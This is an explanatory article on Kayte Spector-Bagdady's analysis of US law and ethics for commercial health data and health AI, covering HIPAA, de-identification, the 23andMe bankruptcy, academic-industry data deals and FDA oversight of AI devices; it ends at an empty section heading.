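# Kayte Spector-Bagdady on the legal and ethical governance of commercial health AI

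## Who is Kayte Spector-Bagdady, and which rules apply to health data and health AI?

Kayte Spector-Bagdady is an American lawyer and bioethicist at the University of Michigan Medical School. She studies how law and institutional practice shape what happens to patients' data after an appointment, including when a company wants the data to build artificial intelligence. Hospital records combine diagnoses, scans, test results and doctors' notes, and developers use them to train software that, for example, reads X-rays or predicts which patients will need more care. No single US law governs that use. The rules depend on who collected the data, who holds them now and whether they still include the patient's name. In much of her work, Spector-Bagdady argues that these factors are a poor basis for the rules.

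### From device lawyer to data ethicist

Spector-Bagdady earned degrees in law and bioethics at the University of Pennsylvania. She began as counsel to drug and device companies, where she worked on consumer advertising and trained sales representatives to follow the rules. In *Kayte Spector-Bagdady*, a first-person profile from the University of Michigan, she recalls puzzling in that job over whether a genetic test became a diagnostic device because its advertisement promised that customers could "do things a little differently" for their health.

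The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates a product as a medical device when its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, and advertising is evidence of that intent. Software can meet this definition, though some software that gives clinicians recommendations about a patient does not. Depending on the risk, the maker of software that meets the definition may need FDA authorization before selling it. Spector-Bagdady (2025) reported in *The Genetic Data Market* that the FDA had authorized about 1,000 AI-enabled medical devices by September 2025, most of them in radiology.

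She concluded from the job that health law is often vague and that companies fill the gap themselves, usually with industry "best practice" recommendations. She saw the same gap from the government's side as associate director of President Obama's bioethics commission from 2010 to 2015. In her account, legislatures move too fast to absorb the science, while agencies move so slowly that they apply old regulations to new technology. Meanwhile, companies write the working rules, and they tend to favor rules that help sell the product.

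She then moved to Michigan, after some other schools had told her in job interviews that nobody could build a career on data governance. Her University of Michigan faculty page, *Kayte Spector-Bagdady*, lists her as director of Michigan Bioethics, chair of the medical school's Research Ethics Committee, and ethicist on the Human Data and Biospecimen Release Committee of Michigan Medicine, the university's academic medical center (a hospital system joined to a medical school). The release committee developed the hospital's policy on sharing data with companies. Spector-Bagdady argues that hospitals should set stricter rules for themselves than the law does, and having done this work gives her both inside knowledge and a stake in the debate.

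### One patient, several sets of rules

Data from ordinary care fall under HIPAA, the US health privacy law of 1996. It binds hospitals, clinicians, insurers and their contractors, and covers "protected health information", which is health information that identifies a person or could reasonably do so. A hospital generally needs the patient's authorization to use this information for research, unless a review board waives the requirement. HIPAA's protection depends on who holds the data. Technology firms and app developers operate largely outside the law, as *The Illusory Normativity of Rights-Based AI Regulation* (2025) points out, so a blood sugar reading that is protected in a hospital chart usually has no HIPAA protection when typed into a phone app.

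A separate regulation, the Common Rule, protects people who take part in federally supported research. It dates from 1991, and federal agencies revised it heavily in 2017. It relies mainly on institutional review boards (IRBs), committees that must approve a study before researchers can enroll anyone. Spector-Bagdady traces IRBs to the aftermath of the Public Health Service's research at Tuskegee, Alabama, which ended only in 1972. The subjects had not given informed consent, but in her view their consent would not have made the experiment acceptable. IRBs exist partly to prevent researchers from even asking people to join such experiments.

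Outside those two regimes, she told an interviewer in Michigan Medicine's *Kayte Spector-Bagdady on the Bioethics of Data and AI in Healthcare* (2026), there are "almost no laws" and protection depends on the contract. This slightly exaggerates, because the Federal Trade Commission can pursue companies that break their privacy promises and a few states have passed consumer health data laws. But it describes fairly well the position of people who sent saliva to 23andMe, the consumer genetic testing company. Spector-Bagdady was a customer herself, and deleted her data when the company went bankrupt and faced a sale. She asks whether health information should be property that a bankruptcy court can award to the highest bidder, and whether people who click through a contract understand that they are giving up privacy.

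In Spector-Bagdady's favorite example, a woman comes to the University of Michigan for care, and a researcher there later recruits her into a study. As a patient, she signs a general consent form. The 2018 version, Michigan Medicine's *General Consent for Healthcare Services and Important Patient Information*, let staff and trainees use her records for teaching and research. It also had her donate any tissue left over from tests or surgery, which the hospital could pass on to "any entity for any lawful purpose". Those terms appeared between a paragraph on insurance billing and a notice about HIV testing, without any mention that the entity might be a company.

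As a research participant, she gets a good deal more. An IRB has weighed the study's risks against its benefits before anyone approaches her, and her consent form has to explain the purpose, procedures and risks. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026), the form must also disclose whether researchers may reuse her specimens without asking again and, where it applies, whether anyone may profit. Spector-Bagdady's slides for an NIH Collaboratory talk, *Data Sharing and Privacy and Consent Implications for the Collaboratory* (2021), reproduce such a form. The form states that participants' samples may go to researchers around the world and to companies, and that participants will have no claim on the proceeds. The same woman may therefore be told about the possible commercial use of one blood sample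 but not another.

Michigan has since revised the clinical form so that, as Spector-Bagdady put it in June 2026, everybody gets "the same amount of information no matter what the law said". The revision changes what patients are told, but HIPAA and the Common Rule apply as before, and being better informed does not give patients an IRB's review or a right to refuse. The hospital also offers a two-page leaflet by Spector-Bagdady, *Research and Patient Privacy*, last revised in October 2025, which explains why researchers want records and leftover specimens. It does not mention companies, though it directs readers to a fuller website. In November 2026, the medical school's review boards (IRBMED) issued a new *Standard Informed Consent Template* for research, which separates sharing during a study from reuse afterwards.

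Study participants don't always get the fuller explanation either. Some trials compare treatments within routine care, and an IRB may waive consent for them if the risk is minimal, the waiver does not harm participants' rights and welfare, and the research would be impracticable without it. Spector-Bagdady observed in the 2021 talk that patients in such a trial may not know they are in research and may never have agreed to anyone's reuse of their data. Once de-identified, their data can be shared on the same terms as data from participants who consented.

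### What happens when the names come off

*Guidance on De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012), from the federal health department (HHS), describes two ways a hospital can de-identify a record under HIPAA. Under the first, Safe Harbor, the hospital deletes 18 kinds of information, including names, telephone numbers, medical record numbers and most dates, and must not actually know of a way to identify the patient from what is left. Under the second, Expert Determination, someone with the right statistical training analyzes the data and documents that the risk of identification is very small. HIPAA stops applying to a dataset that passes either test, because the dataset no longer contains protected health information.

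Under the Common Rule's separate test, a person counts as a "human subject" if a researcher interacts with her for the study or uses private information from which her identity "may readily be ascertained". A researcher who receives old records without identifiers does neither, so the study has no human subject in the legal sense, and the rule requires neither IRB review nor consent. The same applies if the hospital replaces names with codes and keeps the key, as *Lessons from HeLa Cells* describes, provided that an agreement bars the researcher from seeing the key.

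So editing a record once can take it out of both regimes. *Open Data Sharing in Clinical Research and Participants Privacy* (2025) notes that other legal, ethical or institutional limits may remain. But the hospital chooses or negotiates most of these. In *Sharing Health Data and Biospecimens with Industry*, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Spector-Bagdady and co-authors described the result as "substantial discretion" for each organization.

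A lawsuit over University of Chicago records shows how little a patient can do about that discretion. The university gave Google de-identified records of all its adult patients over a five-year period for machine learning work. A patient named Dinerstein sued, arguing among other things that HIPAA allows no more than a cost-based fee when a hospital shares protected information for research. The university had received a perpetual license to the resulting models, and the judge wrote that this "appears to qualify as direct or indirect remuneration". She dismissed the case anyway in 2020, and a federal appeals court later rejected it too.

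The legal reasoning is that a record can't expose anyone if nobody can trace it, which holds only as long as tracing is hard. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Paradox of De-identification*, argue that tracing clinical notes is no longer hard. Safe Harbor was written for tables, with a column for the name and a column for the birth date. A doctor's note also contains details of the patient's life that correlate with their identity, and deleting 18 kinds of identifier leaves many of these details for a language model to use.

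A team searched the scientific literature for reports of patients re-identified from public health datasets and found none, according to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center's *Risks of Sharing De-Identified Health Care Data for Research Purposes Are Low* (2022). This is evidence against the assumption that de-identification routinely fails. It is less reassuring about the present, because such a search finds only published cases, and 2022 was early for models that can compare a note with everything else a person has left online.

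### Genetic data

Deleting identifiers works when the identifying part of a record can be separated from the useful part, which isn't possible with a genome. Spector-Bagdady describes the debate as a conflict between two facts. A sequence alone does not reveal whose it is, because attaching a name requires something to compare it with, such as a genealogy database in which a cousin has enrolled. But a long enough sequence can belong to only one person (identical twins aside), and a researcher cannot remove that uniqueness without removing the data.

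Whether genetic data count as identifiable depends on the law. The Congressional Research Service explains that under the Common Rule, a genome sequence without a name or address attached is not readily identifiable, so research on it needs no consent. Other laws always treat genetic data as identifiable, which Spector-Bagdady calls "crazy" given that the data are the same. In the European Union, data labeled "de-identified" are still personal if someone could identify the individual by combining them with other information, according to *An expert consensus on identification likelihood in NeuroImaging data* (2026).

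In 2015, US regulators proposed bringing all human biospecimens under the Common Rule, whether or not they were identifiable. *Our Theater of Anonymity* links the proposal to public anger over cases like that of Henrietta Lacks, whose cells became a hugely profitable laboratory line without her knowledge. Of roughly 2,000 comments on the draft rule, Spector-Bagdady counted 1,520 that discussed this proposal, and about 1,480 of those opposed it. The final rule left out non-identifiable specimens. Instead, it required regulators to re-examine the meaning of "identifiable" within a year and every four years after that, and to assess which new techniques can undo de-identification.

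Spector-Bagdady returned to the question with Jeremy Seeman, S. Marcus and D. Maust in a preprint dated July 31, 2026, *Identifying "Identifiability:" From Regulatory Illusions to Techno-normative Frameworks to Protect Health Data Privacy*. The title suggests that some part of the current legal treatment of identifiability is illusory, and that privacy protection needs frameworks that join technical standards to ethical ones. It doesn't specify what such a framework would require or who would enforce it. Combining technical and ethical standards fits the interests of Seeman, who studies differential privacy, a technique that adds calibrated noise to published results so that they reveal little about any one person. Seeman has also written about the gap between mathematical definitions of privacy and those used in law and ethics.

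### Too protective, and not protective enough

Better de-identification would not fully resolve Spector-Bagdady's objection. She holds that the law on research data is too protective in some respects and not protective enough in others, because the people who wrote the research rules had in mind harm that was, in the words of her 2021 slides, "individual, physical, and profound". Nobody is physically injured when a researcher analyzes last year's blood test, so safeguards designed for drug trials can be stricter than the risk warrants. Data research can instead cause a breach of privacy, a biased algorithm, or the use of someone's tissue for a purpose she finds wrong. The law offers no protection against that last harm once her name has been removed.

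The charge of overprotection is the easier half to dispute. IRBs can waive consent. Since the 2017 revision, researchers can also ask people once for "broad consent" to later studies, and the Common Rule exempts reuse of identifiable records that HIPAA already governs. So for much data research, the rules cause delay and paperwork more than they prohibit the work. Her comparison with companies is stronger. In *Governing secondary research use of health data and specimens* (Spector-Bagdady, 2021), she argued that federally funded researchers at academic medical centers work under strict rules while companies collecting similar data do not, and that this has put the centers at a disadvantage in assembling the large datasets that modern research needs. A company that studies its own customers with its own money can often avoid both HIPAA and the Common Rule.

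For the other half, she relies on what patients tell researchers. In a 2017 survey of people with cancer by Jagsi and colleagues, which she cites in the slides, 9 percent were uncomfortable with university researchers having access to de-identified medical information, 16 percent with drug companies and 48 percent with insurers. Only the user of the data differed, and neither HIPAA's checklist nor the Common Rule's definition of a human subject takes the user into account. Spector-Bagdady counts unwelcome uses of de-identified data as a harm to dignity, though one can reply that discomfort is not injury and that a use nobody can trace to a patient leaves her no worse off. Spector-Bagdady adds that the benefits of such research go to the data's holder or to the public at large, while any risk stays with the individual.

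Spector-Bagdady does not expect legislators to fix this soon. Her 2021 article proposed that academic medical centers set their own standards for selling data, using companies' data, and informing their patients. Michigan had already taken some steps in that direction. Its policy required review of data and specimens even after de-identification, with no exemption for material collected under older rules.

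## How do patient data reach AI companies, and what should hospitals and universities ask in return?

The most direct route is a contract between a hospital and a company, like the one that gave Google the University of Chicago's records. Spector-Bagdady (2023), in *Consent Does Not Scale*, described hospitals as "inundated with requests" from industry for patients' tissue and the accompanying information. Companies value hospital records because patients have a strong reason to tell a doctor the truth, and insurers often pay clinicians to write it down in detail. Hospitals have reason to agree because industry money helps support their biobanks (stores of blood and tissue for research). Terms differ between hospitals and sometimes between doctors.

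Other companies receive data when a doctor orders a test or service from them. For example, a doctor sends a patient's sample to a genetic testing firm, which returns a result and keeps the data for its own research and products. Some home monitoring platforms work the same way. A company can also gain access to patient data by buying ownership in clinics. In 2024, the insurance group UnitedHealth acquired ownership in more than 100 outpatient surgical centers.

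Consumer genetic testing companies collect data directly from their customers, without a clinician. 23andMe's customers paid for a kit, and most agreed to let the company use their data for research. They also answered surveys about their diseases, medicines and habits, which gave the company more than four billion pieces of information to compare with their DNA. One academic geneticist enviously told Spector-Bagdady's team that such companies are "not begging for money, the way people in academia are".

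Health apps are a larger group, with more than 337,000 on the market by one 2024 count. Spector-Bagdady told Michigan Medicine (2026) that Facebook had worked with some period-tracking apps to target ads to users based on where they were in their cycle. Hospital records can also end up in apps. In July 2025 the Trump administration announced a partnership with Google, Apple, Amazon and others to help people send their medical records to companies, partly for AI development. Patients choose to send these records, but HIPAA usually doesn't protect the copy once an app company has it.

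### Shadow health records

A company can learn about someone's health without receiving a medical record. In Spector-Bagdady's example, a person never says she has diabetes but buys insulin at CVS, the pharmacy chain. The purchase is health proxy data, which is information that reveals her health without being a medical record. HIPAA generally covers the pharmacy's prescription file, but not a card company's record of the payment or the location history on her phone. Location history can also reveal health information by showing that someone goes to a bar every evening or went once to a reproductive health clinic.

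Data brokers, which collect and resell personal information, combine purchases and other traces that each reveal little on their own into a profile, or shadow health record. People tend to share their working hours on one site and pictures of their children on another, and expect each to stay where they put it, but the broker's business depends on combining them. IQVIA, a health data company that grew out of a broker, reports holding about 400 million "anonymous" patient records.

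Spector-Bagdady wrote about these profiles in *Science* in 2019 with law professors Nicholson Price, Margot Kaminski and Timo Minssen. They wanted clearer rules, partly to let public-interest research go ahead. Medicine at Michigan's *A Shadow of Oneself*, an interview with Price and Spector-Bagdady, describes shadow records as useful to researchers but warns that insurers could also use them to identify and avoid expensive patients. Spector-Bagdady objected mainly to secrecy. In IHPI's *More light needed on medical "shadow records" and "black box" tools*, a University of Michigan news release, she said that industry can help innovation, but that using loopholes to collect people's health data without their knowledge is "predatory".

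### Should a bankruptcy court be able to sell health data?

When 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, its most valuable asset was arguably the genetic data of more than 15 million people. The buyer was TTAM Research Institute, a nonprofit created by 23andMe's founder and long-time chief executive, so the data stayed under familiar leadership. But in *The precarious future of consumer genetic privacy* (Ram, Prince and colleagues, 2025), Spector-Bagdady and four co-authors expected the next sale of this kind to involve an unrelated buyer, perhaps with weaker privacy protections. They considered the bills then before Congress inadequate.

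Customers could delete their data before the sale, which helps those who hear the news in time. But deletion usually can't recall data that a company has already given to research partners. Spector-Bagdady asks a more basic question about the case, which is whether health data should count as property at all.

She leaves the question open. Calling the data property would not settle it, because someone would still have to decide who owns them. If customers owned their genomes, the company could not sell the data without their permission. *Genetic Property Governance*, a legal paper by Simana, criticizes US law for recognizing only one owner of a person's genome at a time, when several parties may have a fair claim. In a US national survey, *Evolving public views on the value of one's DNA* (2020), about half of respondents would provide genomic data for payment, while about 12 percent would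 donate them. But agreeing to sell one's own data is different from letting a court sell them to pay a company's creditors.

Tight restrictions on sales, such as a ban, could also leave valuable data unused. In *Impact of the 23andMe Bankruptcy on Preserving the Public Benefit*, LoTempio, Donohue and colleagues (2025) worried less about privacy than about a company keeping to itself data that could be valuable to science and public health. *When genomics companies act as biobanks* (2026) suggests that these companies do a biobank's work but are regulated as consumer businesses, without a biobank's duties of long-term care and public benefit. If such duties bound every later owner of the data, they would do more to address both privacy risks and the loss of public benefit than deciding whether data are property.

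### What geneticists accept in return for data

Spector-Bagdady's best evidence on how academics deal with companies comes from genetics. Between 2020 and 2022, she and her colleagues interviewed 23 US academic geneticists and surveyed almost 300 more. They asked about governments, consortia and companies as data stewards, the bodies that hold databases and decide who may use them. *A Double-Edged Sword* (Spector-Bagdady, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) reported some of the interviews, and Spector-Bagdady drew the project together in *The Genetic Data Market*.

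Of the researchers, 84 percent worked with government stewards and 21 percent with private ones. Private stewards were more likely to limit data sharing at and after publication, and some agreements kept researchers from publishing in journals that require authors to share their data. Government stewards were the least likely to demand authorship or a review before submission, conditions that give the data's owner some say over how researchers interpret the data.

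The full survey article, *Differences Between Government, Consortium, and Private Database Stewards* (2026), by Amanda Greene and colleagues, matches this account in most respects. It reports a sample of 294 and finds that private stewards were the least likely to let users release a full dataset, even though more than half of respondents reported using federal funds for such research. The two papers differ on the trend. The 2025 paper describes academics as "increasingly" using private data, while Greene and colleagues refer to a recent move away from private databases. Spector-Bagdady's source for the increase is a 2019 study of publications, and the chart in Spector-Bagdady (2020), a blog post on the same subject, ends in 2017. Private use may have grown for years and then declined. Either way, the survey does not show a steady shift toward private databases in academic genetics.

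The more troubling finding is that researchers spent grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder, on staff, analysis, data cleaning and access in these private collaborations. The public can therefore pay for work whose data other scientists can't check or reuse. A company's restrictions may also conflict with the NIH's requirement that grantees share data.

Researchers agree to this mostly because the data are already there. One interviewee called collecting data "one of the most horrific experiences known to man". Researchers who use NIH money to generate their own data must also prepare the data for others to use. That work often falls to junior staff, who get little credit for it, and the grant may run out before most of it needs to be done. Some researchers fear that a rival will publish first. When choosing a database, the respondents cared more about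 easy access and size than about later limits on publishing or sharing.

These results have limits. *Genetic Researchers' Use of and Interest in Research With Diverse Ancestral Groups* (2024), an earlier article by Jaffe and colleagues on the same survey, notes that people with strong opinions about databases may have been more likely to respond. Several people gave up on the survey because the three categories of steward confused them. The respondents were geneticists, most of whom want data to analyze, and AI developers may bargain differently.

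### Missing ancestries

Another weakness of the databases is that most of the people in them have European ancestry. In one major catalog of studies linking genes to traits, 78 percent of participants were of European ancestry and 2.4 percent were of African ancestry. Findings from such data may not hold for people of other ancestries. The survey found no significant difference in diversity between private, government and consortium databases, although some interviewees suspected that private ones were the least diverse.

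When asked directly, the great majority of survey respondents said they wanted to work with data from non-European groups, but no one interviewed about how they chose a database raised diversity without prompting. Spector-Bagdady's explanation is that researchers didn't see it as a realistic option. The survey also found no link between a researcher's own race, gender or seniority and the ancestries they studied. She concludes that the structure of academic work matters more than individual preference, because someone who needs publications for promotion will use the large dataset that already exists.

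This fits the evidence, though it also limits what any agreement with industry could achieve. If government databases have the same gaps, stricter terms for companies won't fill them. Hospitals can fill some gaps without a company's agreement. At Michigan, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues found that people who joined the hospital's genetic research database were disproportionately older white men, partly because staff did most of the recruiting in the surgery waiting area, where they were overrepresented. Michigan could broaden the database by also recruiting elsewhere.

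### Computing power

Until recently, a hospital with good records held much of what a company needed. Machine learning has made computing power a scarce resource too, because training a model on millions of genomes or scans takes large numbers of graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform thousands of calculations at once. Spector-Bagdady reported in 2025 that the University of Michigan had access to 300 GPUs, while OpenAI had 16,000 at one site in Texas. That year Michigan joined an OpenAI program that offered universities $50 million in research funding and access to the company's computers.

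The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, since a university can rent computing power and does not need to train a system like ChatGPT to study heart disease. But Clayton, Rose and colleagues (2025) warn in *Biomedical data repositories require governance for artificial intelligence/machine learning applications* that repeatedly refining a model on rented machines can become extremely expensive. A university that can't afford this may have to take its data to a company that can, and needing the company's help weakens its bargaining position when it should be setting terms.

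### Trading expertise for conditions

In 2021 Spector-Bagdady thought academic medical centers had more bargaining power than they used, because they received over $12 billion a year in NIH funding. By 2025 their position had weakened because the Trump administration had canceled about $11 billion in research grants and companies were collecting more health data themselves. She now argues that academia's most valuable remaining asset is expertise. Researchers who negotiate alone will usually accept the terms that get their next paper published, so institutions should set the terms for all of them. In *ELSIcon2024*, an editorial introducing her paper, Dolan, Cho and Lee (2025) say more bluntly that universities should withhold expertise from companies that refuse to comply.

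Spector-Bagdady has good evidence that companies want this expertise. 23andMe's customers reported their own health information, which regulators initially distrusted. Publishing with academics in leading journals helped show that the information was usable, and in 2015 the company made a $60 million deal with Genentech for drug development. It also advertised its work with the University of Chicago, Stanford and the Broad Institute, so even a company with plenty of money and data may need its academic partners' reputations.

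The part about individual researchers is convincing too. In the survey, they put access ahead of later restrictions, as one would expect of people on short contracts. The case that institutions would do better is harder to make. University offices usually sign data agreements already, and Spector-Bagdady wrote in 2020 that it was unclear how those agreements handled the NIH's sharing policies. The University of Chicago bargained with Google as an institution, and the license it got in return benefited the university. With federal grants shrinking, administrators may want industry money even more than their professors do. Walker's (2025) commentary on the paper raises this difficulty in its title, *Governing Academic–Industry Genomic Partnerships for the Public Interest in a Corporatized Academy*.

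She points to campus bans on drug sales representatives as a precedent. In the 2000s, amid criticism of the meals and travel that drug companies gave doctors, Yale, Stanford, the University of Pennsylvania and the University of California, Davis, banned the representatives in quick succession, and many other hospitals followed. Doctors at these centers then prescribed the promoted drugs less and alternatives, often cheaper generics, more. The study she cites measured an association, so other changes may have contributed. Still, evidence that an ethics policy changed what doctors did is rare, and the example shows that a few prestigious schools can start a norm without waiting for Congress.

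The analogy is weaker when it comes to what the institution gives up. Medical schools that barred sales representatives lost some free lunches, but a school that turns away an AI company may lose research money, computing power and publications. The company can still go to another hospital, buy data from a broker or hire the professor. A ban on sales representatives is also easy to enforce, because people can see whether they are in the building. Checking whether a company has kept a promise about data sharing requires access to its records and staff time to review them.

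Spector-Bagdady mostly leaves open what the conditions should be. She wants companies to support research that applies to, or is aimed at, historically excluded communities, but says that a full account of the policies is outside the paper's scope. She doesn't specify how much data a company must release, who would check, or what would happen if it broke its commitments. Many proposals already exist. In *Translating Commercial Health Data Privacy Ethics into Change*, Spector-Bagdady and Price (2023) counted "hundreds of articles" on the ethics of commercial health data and saw the main problem as putting them into practice. But institutions still need to know which terms are important enough to justify refusing a lucrative contract.

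Price returned to the subject as a critic in *The European Health Data Space as a Compass for Academic/Industry Collaborations* (Lenarczyk, Smith and Price, 2025). The three found Spector-Bagdady's call timely and attractive but were wary of expecting too much, and too much certainty, from industry. They look instead to an EU system in which public bodies will decide on requests from researchers and companies to reuse health data for permitted purposes. Under such a system, a hospital would not have to secure terms for the public in each negotiation. The United States has nothing comparable, which is why Spector-Bagdady looks to institutions.

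### Michigan's release committee

Michigan Medicine's release committee, on which Spector-Bagdady sits, comes closest to a working model. She and her co-authors described the approach in a 2020 *New England Journal of Medicine* article. The committee reviews more than de-identification, so it has to consider whether the hospital should share the data as well as whether it is allowed to.

According to the University of Michigan profile, the National Academy of Medicine published the approach as a "best practice" study, and the World Health Organization described it in a report on AI for health. This shows that other institutions found the design useful, but not whether the committee has improved a deal or stopped a bad one. Better evidence would be how often the committee refuses and what companies do next.

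The committee also controls access to data, whereas her 2025 argument concerns what faculty know. A hospital can require permission to use a database, but it has much less control over a professor's knowledge. Faculty who value their independence may resent an employer that tells them which companies they can work with. A university could refuse to sign research contracts that lack certain terms, which would cover formal partnerships but probably not all private consulting.

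Funders may be better placed to impose conditions, because they can reach many universities at once. A university bound by a funder's terms can't offer companies looser ones to compete with other universities unless it gives up the grant. From 2022, Spector-Bagdady chaired the American Heart Association's data privacy and security committee and led the writing of a data policy for its $462 million research portfolio.

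### The case for moving faster

Ziad Obermeyer, a physician and AI researcher at Berkeley, thinks the bigger danger is too little access. In *Testimony Before the Committee on Oversight & Government Reform* (Obermeyer 2025), he told Congress about his work on sudden cardiac death, which kills over 300,000 Americans a year. Implanted defibrillators can prevent many of these deaths, but doctors struggle to identify who needs one. His team trained an AI system to predict the risk from an electrocardiogram, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity. Assembling the data took him ten years, and he eventually did the work with collaborators in Sweden because it was quicker there.

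Obermeyer asked the government to make vendors of medical record software supply scans and heart tracings for a reasonable fee, and to have federal agencies deliver data within days. He also wanted official guidance that automated methods of de-identifying images and doctors' notes satisfy HIPAA. He disclosed that he had co-founded Dandelion Health, which builds datasets for health AI, so he may gain commercially from easier access, though that doesn't change the ten-year figure.

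Obermeyer's argument reveals a risk in Spector-Bagdady's proposal. A 2020 study that she cites found that over 70 percent of the AI algorithms it examined had been trained on data from just California, Massachusetts and New York. If hospitals elsewhere hold out for better terms, developers may keep relying on those states, and the patients she most wants to include could be left out. Setting conditions on who benefits also involves choosing which research deserves data. Obermeyer opposes letting the government make that choice, and the same objection could apply to universities.

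His proposal is riskier for doctors' notes than he allows. If Jiang and colleagues are right about such notes, official approval of a quick method could give hospitals false confidence. He also found the work easier in Sweden, under Europe's data rules, which complicates the case against regulation. Some of the delay he describes seems to come from administration and from vendors guarding their systems, and a hospital could reduce both without dropping its conditions.

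To protect privacy, Obermeyer proposes letting researchers work inside secure computer systems, with heavy penalties for misuse. Clayton and colleagues describe two NIH-funded projects that show how this can work in practice. AI-READI, a diabetes dataset, lets registered users with a license download a watermarked copy for diabetes research. Other uses require committee approval and a signed agreement. CHoRUS combines de-identified records from 14 healthcare centers and does not let users take the data away. A hospital could offer companies fast access on similar terms and cut them off if they broke the rules. It would still have to negotiate who owns the resulting model and whether other scientists can check the work.

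## Who should decide whether a health AI product is good enough, and who answers when it fails?

Once a company has turned patient data into a product, someone has to decide whether the product is good enough for patient care. The FDA makes that decision for new drugs but only for some AI products, and hospitals can install many tools that no regulator has examined.

### What the FDA reviews

In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress narrowed the legal definition of a medical device, which reduced the FDA's authority over software. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the act excluded from the definition administrative software, electronic patient records, programs that store or display certain data, wellness tools unrelated to disease, and some clinical decision support software.

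Exempt tools can still affect patients. A program that schedules operating rooms, for instance, may change how long someone waits for urgent surgery. This example comes from *AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow* (Angus, Khera and colleagues, October 2025), the report of a summit convened by the medical journal *JAMA*. Spector-Bagdady is one of the report's roughly 50 authors.

The exemption for clinical decision support software causes the most argument. It may cover a program that reads a patient's chart and suggests a diagnosis to a doctor, but it can't cover one that analyzes a scan, which helps explain why radiology dominates the FDA's list of authorized AI devices. *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a summary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that the software must also let clinicians check the basis for a recommendation themselves, so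 that they don't rely primarily on the software. The exemption therefore assumes that clinicians are able to do this checking. That is a lot to assume with newer models, which are so complex that, as Angus and colleagues note, even a description of their mathematics may reveal little about how they will perform in a clinic.

Most AI devices that need authorization count as moderate risk. Their makers usually have to show that the product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market in its intended use, technology and test performance, but not necessarily that patients do better with it. Makers can also submit a plan for future software changes and then make those changes without a new application each time.

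The FDA's list had 1,614 AI-enabled devices in September 2026, up from 1,451 at the end of 2025. None used generative AI, which produces new text or images, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026). Yet generative AI is already common in clinics, where health systems are rapidly adopting scribes that listen to appointments and write the doctor's notes. Some of these scribes also suggest diagnoses.

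In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on how it should regulate generative AI devices. Under one idea, modeled on physician training, a maker would first test its product on benchmarks and then confirm its competence in clinical use. The agency also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale if the product is monitored more closely afterwards, as Digital Health Insights reported. The FDA received more than 500 comments, with little agreement, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

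### Could review hold back useful tools?

Scott Gottlieb, who ran the FDA from 2017 to 2019, worries about too much review. In *New FDA Policies Could Limit the Full Value of AI in Medicine*, Gottlieb (2025) objected to the agency's 2022 guidance on decision support software. Under that guidance, software could count as a device because clinicians used it for urgent decisions, or because it combined scans, laboratory results and consultation reports in ways they couldn't easily follow. Gottlieb argued that almost any AI built into medical record software could then count as a device, and perhaps the whole record system with it, so vendors would leave out useful features to avoid review.

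He cited a study in which ChatGPT-4 reasoned better than the participating doctors, but giving doctors access to it did not significantly improve their decisions. He attributed this partly to their having to open it separately from the patient's record. He would let vendors sell built-in tools without premarket review if the tools met FDA criteria for design and validation and left the decision to the clinician. The FDA would then check how the tools performed in practice.

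The FDA has since moved toward his position. In January 2026 it replaced the 2022 guidance and stopped treating urgency alone as a reason to regulate. National Law Review pointed out that the agency had defended some of the abandoned positions only a year earlier, when it rejected a petition against them. The FDA will also generally not enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other criteria. It did not define "clinically appropriate", so developers have some room to decide what qualifies.

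Under the new guidance, software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and laboratory results can escape review, but software that predicts an imminent cardiac event still can't, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator*. Goodman and Morgan (2026) responded in *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* that safety research has to keep pace with tools that the FDA has made easier to deploy.

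Gottlieb is probably right that vendors design around regulation, but the record of sepsis alerts, which warn staff that a patient may be developing a life-threatening reaction to infection, is a reason for caution. Hospitals adopted one such system without a prior peer-reviewed evaluation, and it turned out to miss many cases and raise many false alarms. Doctors who review alerts can dismiss the false ones, but they can't catch missed cases that way. Gottlieb's plan would catch such failures only if the design criteria were demanding or someone reliably measured performance after installation.

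### Who else could check?

The FDA's powers are better suited to overseeing products before they are sold than after. Congress recently ordered the agency to report whether it needs new authority to monitor AI devices in use. According to the Congressional Research Service, some parties want the agency to have such authority, while others think its existing powers are flexible enough. The JAMA Summit authors say the agency's resources also limit what it can cover.

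Spector-Bagdady's account of recent history gives little reason to count on companies to police themselves. In *The Need for Prospective Integrity Standards for the Use of Generative AI*, she recalls that the Biden administration published a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022 on the premise that industry would build its principles into products. ChatGPT came out a month later, and competitors rushed to release rivals. Experts, some of them from industry, then called for a pause, which never happened. President Trump revoked Biden's later executive order on AI on his first day back in office, and Spector-Bagdady concluded that the future of federal regulation, "if any", was unclear. This evidence concerns the AI industry in general, and a medical device company that depends on hospitals' repeat business may have stronger reasons to be careful.

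Assurance laboratories outside both the government and the developer would test health AI products. Developers could have a model tested for performance and bias before submitting it to the FDA, and small hospitals could use results they couldn't produce themselves. The laboratories would need oversight, but Troy Tazbaz, then head of the FDA's digital health center, said in a 2024 interview reported in Medtech Insight's *AI Assurance Lab Concept Leaves Potential Regulatory Gap* that the agency had no authority to regulate them. Developers might also favor lenient laboratories if they chose and paid them.

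Even an excellent laboratory could only partly determine whether a health AI product is good enough, so a hospital has to do some of the checking itself. A sepsis alert that works in an emergency department may fail on a ward, and one that works at a teaching hospital may fail at a community hospital. The alert's value also depends on who receives it, how they were trained and what else they are doing at the time.

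### What a hospital should check

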